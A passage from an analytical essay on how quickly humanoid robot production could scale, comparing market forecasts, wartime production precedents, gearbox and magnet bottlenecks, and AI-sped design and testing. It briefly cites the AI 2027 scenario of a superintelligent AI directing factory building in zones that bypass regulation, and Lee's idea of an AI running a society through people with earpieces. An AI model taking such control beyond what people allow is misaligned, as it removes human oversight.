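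No product keeps doubling indefinitely, and the humanoid trend is an especially weak guide to future growth. Denain and Rivière point out that it starts from a tiny base and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arms, which have done useful work for decades, take eight years to double. Extending the humanoid trend to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year, which Denain and Rivière consider highly speculative.

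### What the forecasts assume

Market researchers mostly assume that robots improve steadily. IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a similar forecast of 500,000. According to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026), Morgan Stanley has raised its forecasts repeatedly and expects 446,000 a year in China alone by 2030, counting only sales to outside customers. Omdia expects more than 1 million a year by the early 2030s.

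Other forecasts start from an assumed leap in capability. Denain and Rivière suppose that at the end of 2027 robots become able to do a wide range of manual work, making demand almost unlimited. They conclude that the world could clearly make 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggests that converted car factories could be making 1 billion robots a year in perhaps less than five years, though he says it could take much longer.

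AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, goes further. In it, a superintelligent AI is directing factory construction in special economic zones with few regulations by mid-2028, and by the end of that year the zones make 1 million robots of various kinds a month.

The table shows how quickly output would have to double to meet each forecast, starting from an annual rate of 64,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. For comparison, if the fourth quarter matches the third, output in 2026 will have doubled about every seven months.

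| Forecast | Robots a year | Date | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 510,000 | 2030 | 15 months |
| Denain and Rivière, clearly achievable | 1.5–3 million | End of 2030 | 9–12 months |
| Denain and Rivière, plausible | 5–10 million | End of 2030 | 7–8 months |
| Todd | 1 billion | Five years from now | 4 months |
| AI 2027 | 12 million | End of 2028 | 4 months |

IDC's forecast therefore implies that growth will slow by half, while Denain and Rivière's higher range implies that the present pace will last four more years. The comparison is a little unfair to AI 2027, whose robots need not be humanoids. If we also count the 600,000 industrial robots installed each year, output would have to double only about every seven months, but annual installations of industrial robots now take years to double.

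Two further studies examine how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines do much of the manufacturing. They estimate that robot factories using current technology could copy themselves about once a year, and faster as the technology improves. *AI 2027* bases a similar starting figure on the fact that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is weak evidence, because gear-grinding machines are much harder to make per kilogram than cars.

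In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast they could expand if robots supplied the labour and all output went into growth. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half the output went to consumers, the doubling time would be 20 months. The first years would be slower because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to build more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, while robot production would rise to tens of millions within a few years.

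Binder assumes AI that can do any work people do, and he says hardware is not the bottleneck. His evidence is that people have long done skilled work through remote manipulators, and that amputees farm and weld with simple hooks. This supports the view that existing machines are capable enough for many jobs, but it is little evidence of how long they last. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30 an hour of labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. If its hands wear out at $21 an hour, as in the earlier example of a $16,000 hand, payback takes 20 weeks. If it also works at half a person's speed, the savings and the wear both halve, and payback takes 40 weeks. Fragile hands would therefore delay a robot boom without necessarily preventing it, as long as the robots can do the job.

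Lee doubts that such robots are close. He thinks it would take 10–20 years to go from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or 1 billion cheap, repairable robots. If production began at 1,000 a year, it would have to double every seven months to reach 100 million a year in 10 years, or every year to reach 1 billion a year in 20 years. His scaling estimate is therefore not especially slow. His overall forecast is late because he expects a long wait for the prototype.

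Cotra thinks that robots' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. She thinks it more likely than not that within 10 years AI systems will be able to maintain and expand their own physical infrastructure without people, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Lee says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would suggest he was wrong. Humanoid shipments are on course to more than triple in 2026, but he also wants to see robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair, and sales to shows and laboratories are little evidence of that.

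Brooks rejects the premise that today's designs will lead to humanlike skill. In January 2018, he predicted that dexterous robot hands would go on general sale no earlier than 2030, and hoped they would by 2040. In 2025, he wrote that there would be plenty of humanoids in fifteen years, but that they would look like neither people nor today's humanoids. High humanoid sales in the 2030s would therefore not refute him. A better test would be whether robots with humanlike hands were doing varied manual work as cheaply as people.

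### Testing the wartime comparison

Todd, AI 2027, and Denain and Rivière all refer to the Second World War, when car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft. Denain and Rivière compare annual growth before and after several sudden rises in demand. The last column applies the faster rate to humanoids, starting from 64,000 a year.

| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Years to reach 1 billion humanoids a year |
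|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25× | 2.8× | 9 |
| US tanks | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32× | 1.91× | 15 |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1× | 4.65× | 6 |
| Small drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 35 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 18 |

None of these rates reaches 1 billion within Todd's five years, which would take about sevenfold growth each year. Commenting on Todd's essay in the discussion *how quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo offers a "wild guess" that wartime aircraft production grew tenfold in one or two years and then about doubled each year. An early burst of that size is possible while factories and suppliers have spare capacity to convert, but it cannot continue afterwards.

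Denain and Rivière instead use the comparison to adjust an existing growth rate. In the closest cases, a sudden rise in demand multiplied that rate by 1.4–2.2. They assume that by the end of 2027 humanoid makers produce 200,000 robots a year and double output every nine months, or 2.5× growth a year. Applying the multiplier gives 3.5–5.5× growth a year, which would raise output to roughly 10–30 million robots a year after three years. They lower their estimate to 5–10 million because companies would spend much of the first year building factories and waiting for parts.

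Todd bases his figure of 1 billion robots on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, which is enough material for 1.7 billion robots of 80 kg, and he assumes that half of this capacity would remain after the factories are converted. Denain and Rivière use floor space instead, and estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, compared with 0.1 cars. At that rate, all the world's car factories could assemble about 80 million humanoids a year, a twelfth of Todd's estimate. Even this lower estimate assumes that Agility's factory reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 a year.

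Car factories also cannot make most of a robot's joints. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present output of precision gearboxes would support about 500,000 humanoids a year if robots got all of it. If humanoid production keeps growing at its current rate, it would reach that level in the first half of 2028, although gearbox makers are expanding too. Synthetic rubber may be a better precedent for such parts than tanks, because the US government had to create that industry almost from nothing. Doing so took four years, even with wartime powers and funding.

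### How much AI could shorten each stage

Life testing is fairly quick. At one cycle a second, a million cycles take 11.6 days. The 300,000 cycles that makers claim for leading hands take three and a half days, and the 10,000-cycle run that Pei reports for the ORCA hand would take less than three hours. Testing a hand for a year's worth of warehouse grasps, up to 3.7 million, takes up to about six weeks. Better AI cannot shorten the test by making the fingers wear out sooner, and running it much faster would heat the motors and wear the tendons in unrealistic ways.

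The redesigns take longer than the tests. Suppose a hand needs five rounds of redesign, each with four weeks to make new parts and 12 days of testing. That takes 200 days, 60 of them for testing. If AI simulated the gears and tendons well enough to reject bad designs before they were built, and this cut the five rounds to two, it would save four months.

Rare faults take longer to find. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a company must run its robots for a total of about 30,000 hours without a failure. Ten robots running day and night would take 125 days, and 100 robots would take 12 or 13. Building more robots shortens the test, but the company has to build them before it knows whether the design is reliable.

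AI can probably speed up factory planning as much as it can speed up design. It can lay out production lines, compare suppliers, write control software and train staff before the building is ready. But concrete still takes time to set, and gearbox makers need grinding machines from other companies that also have to expand.

Mines take even longer, averaging more than 16 years from discovery of a deposit to production, according to the IEA. That delay hardly matters for the first million robots, which would need about 2,000 tonnes of magnets at 2 kg per robot. Making a billion robots a year would take 2 million tonnes annually, several times current world production.

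Permits depend on governments. In AI 2027, special economic zones bypass them. Henrik Christensen warned Axios that law, regulation and safety have to catch up as well as technology, and his warning applies if there are no such zones.

Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2–10 times faster than past ones. Suppose that design, planning and negotiation take up half of the 37 months from prototype to volume in the earlier example, and AI cuts that half by 90%. The total falls to about 20 months, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even eliminating that half entirely would only double the speed if nothing else changed. A tenfold gain would require machine tools, construction and shipping to speed up as well.

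AI could also reduce the need for scarce finger motors by letting simple grippers do more jobs, as Physical Intelligence's policies did. Needing fewer of these motors would save more time than producing them faster. Denain and Rivière note that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need fully dexterous hands, while widespread use of complex hands could triple the number of gearboxes per robot. Once robots are useful, they can also help build factories and parts, a feedback loop that Denain and Rivière mostly leave out of their estimates.

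### AI directing human workers

People already have capable hands, and AI can direct them through devices many already own. In AI 2027, workers on the new factories receive detailed instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people can, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

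The potential gain is large compared with the output of today's humanoid robots. If such instructions made 10 million construction and factory workers 20% more productive, they would add as much output as 2 million more workers. At half of human efficiency, the 54,000 humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 match the output of 27,000 workers.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. If a worker spends half the day moving materials and using tools, instructions can at most double that worker's output, by removing every pause for thought or advice. The rest of the increase would have to come from better-designed factories, more equipment and people moving from offices to physical jobs. Some skills, such as keeping a steady hand while welding, also take practice, even with instructions through an earpiece.

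More workers would also do little to ease the main bottleneck in humanoid production. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build and 40,000–120,000 to run, which a large country could find without AI's help. AI guidance might help more at gearbox and machine-tool makers, if learning a specialised trade is the slow part there.

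### Work that needs no robot

These lead times don't apply directly to work that AI does through a computer. Binder points out that AI systems now produce original mathematical proofs, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Neither change required new robots. Programming, research and office work could therefore change quickly even if capable humanoids stay scarce into the 2030s, and such change would not show that robots will soon be plentiful.

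Such work still depends on the physical world for chips and electricity. Cotra says AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. If robots remain scarce, people will have to keep building and maintaining the chip factories and power plants that AI needs.

Many jobs combine both kinds of work. A maintenance engineer might spend 40% of the day diagnosing faults, ordering parts and writing reports, and the rest repairing machines. AI could take over the first part without a robot, and the engineer could then do up to two-thirds more repairs. Automating the repairs would still require a robot with good enough hands.
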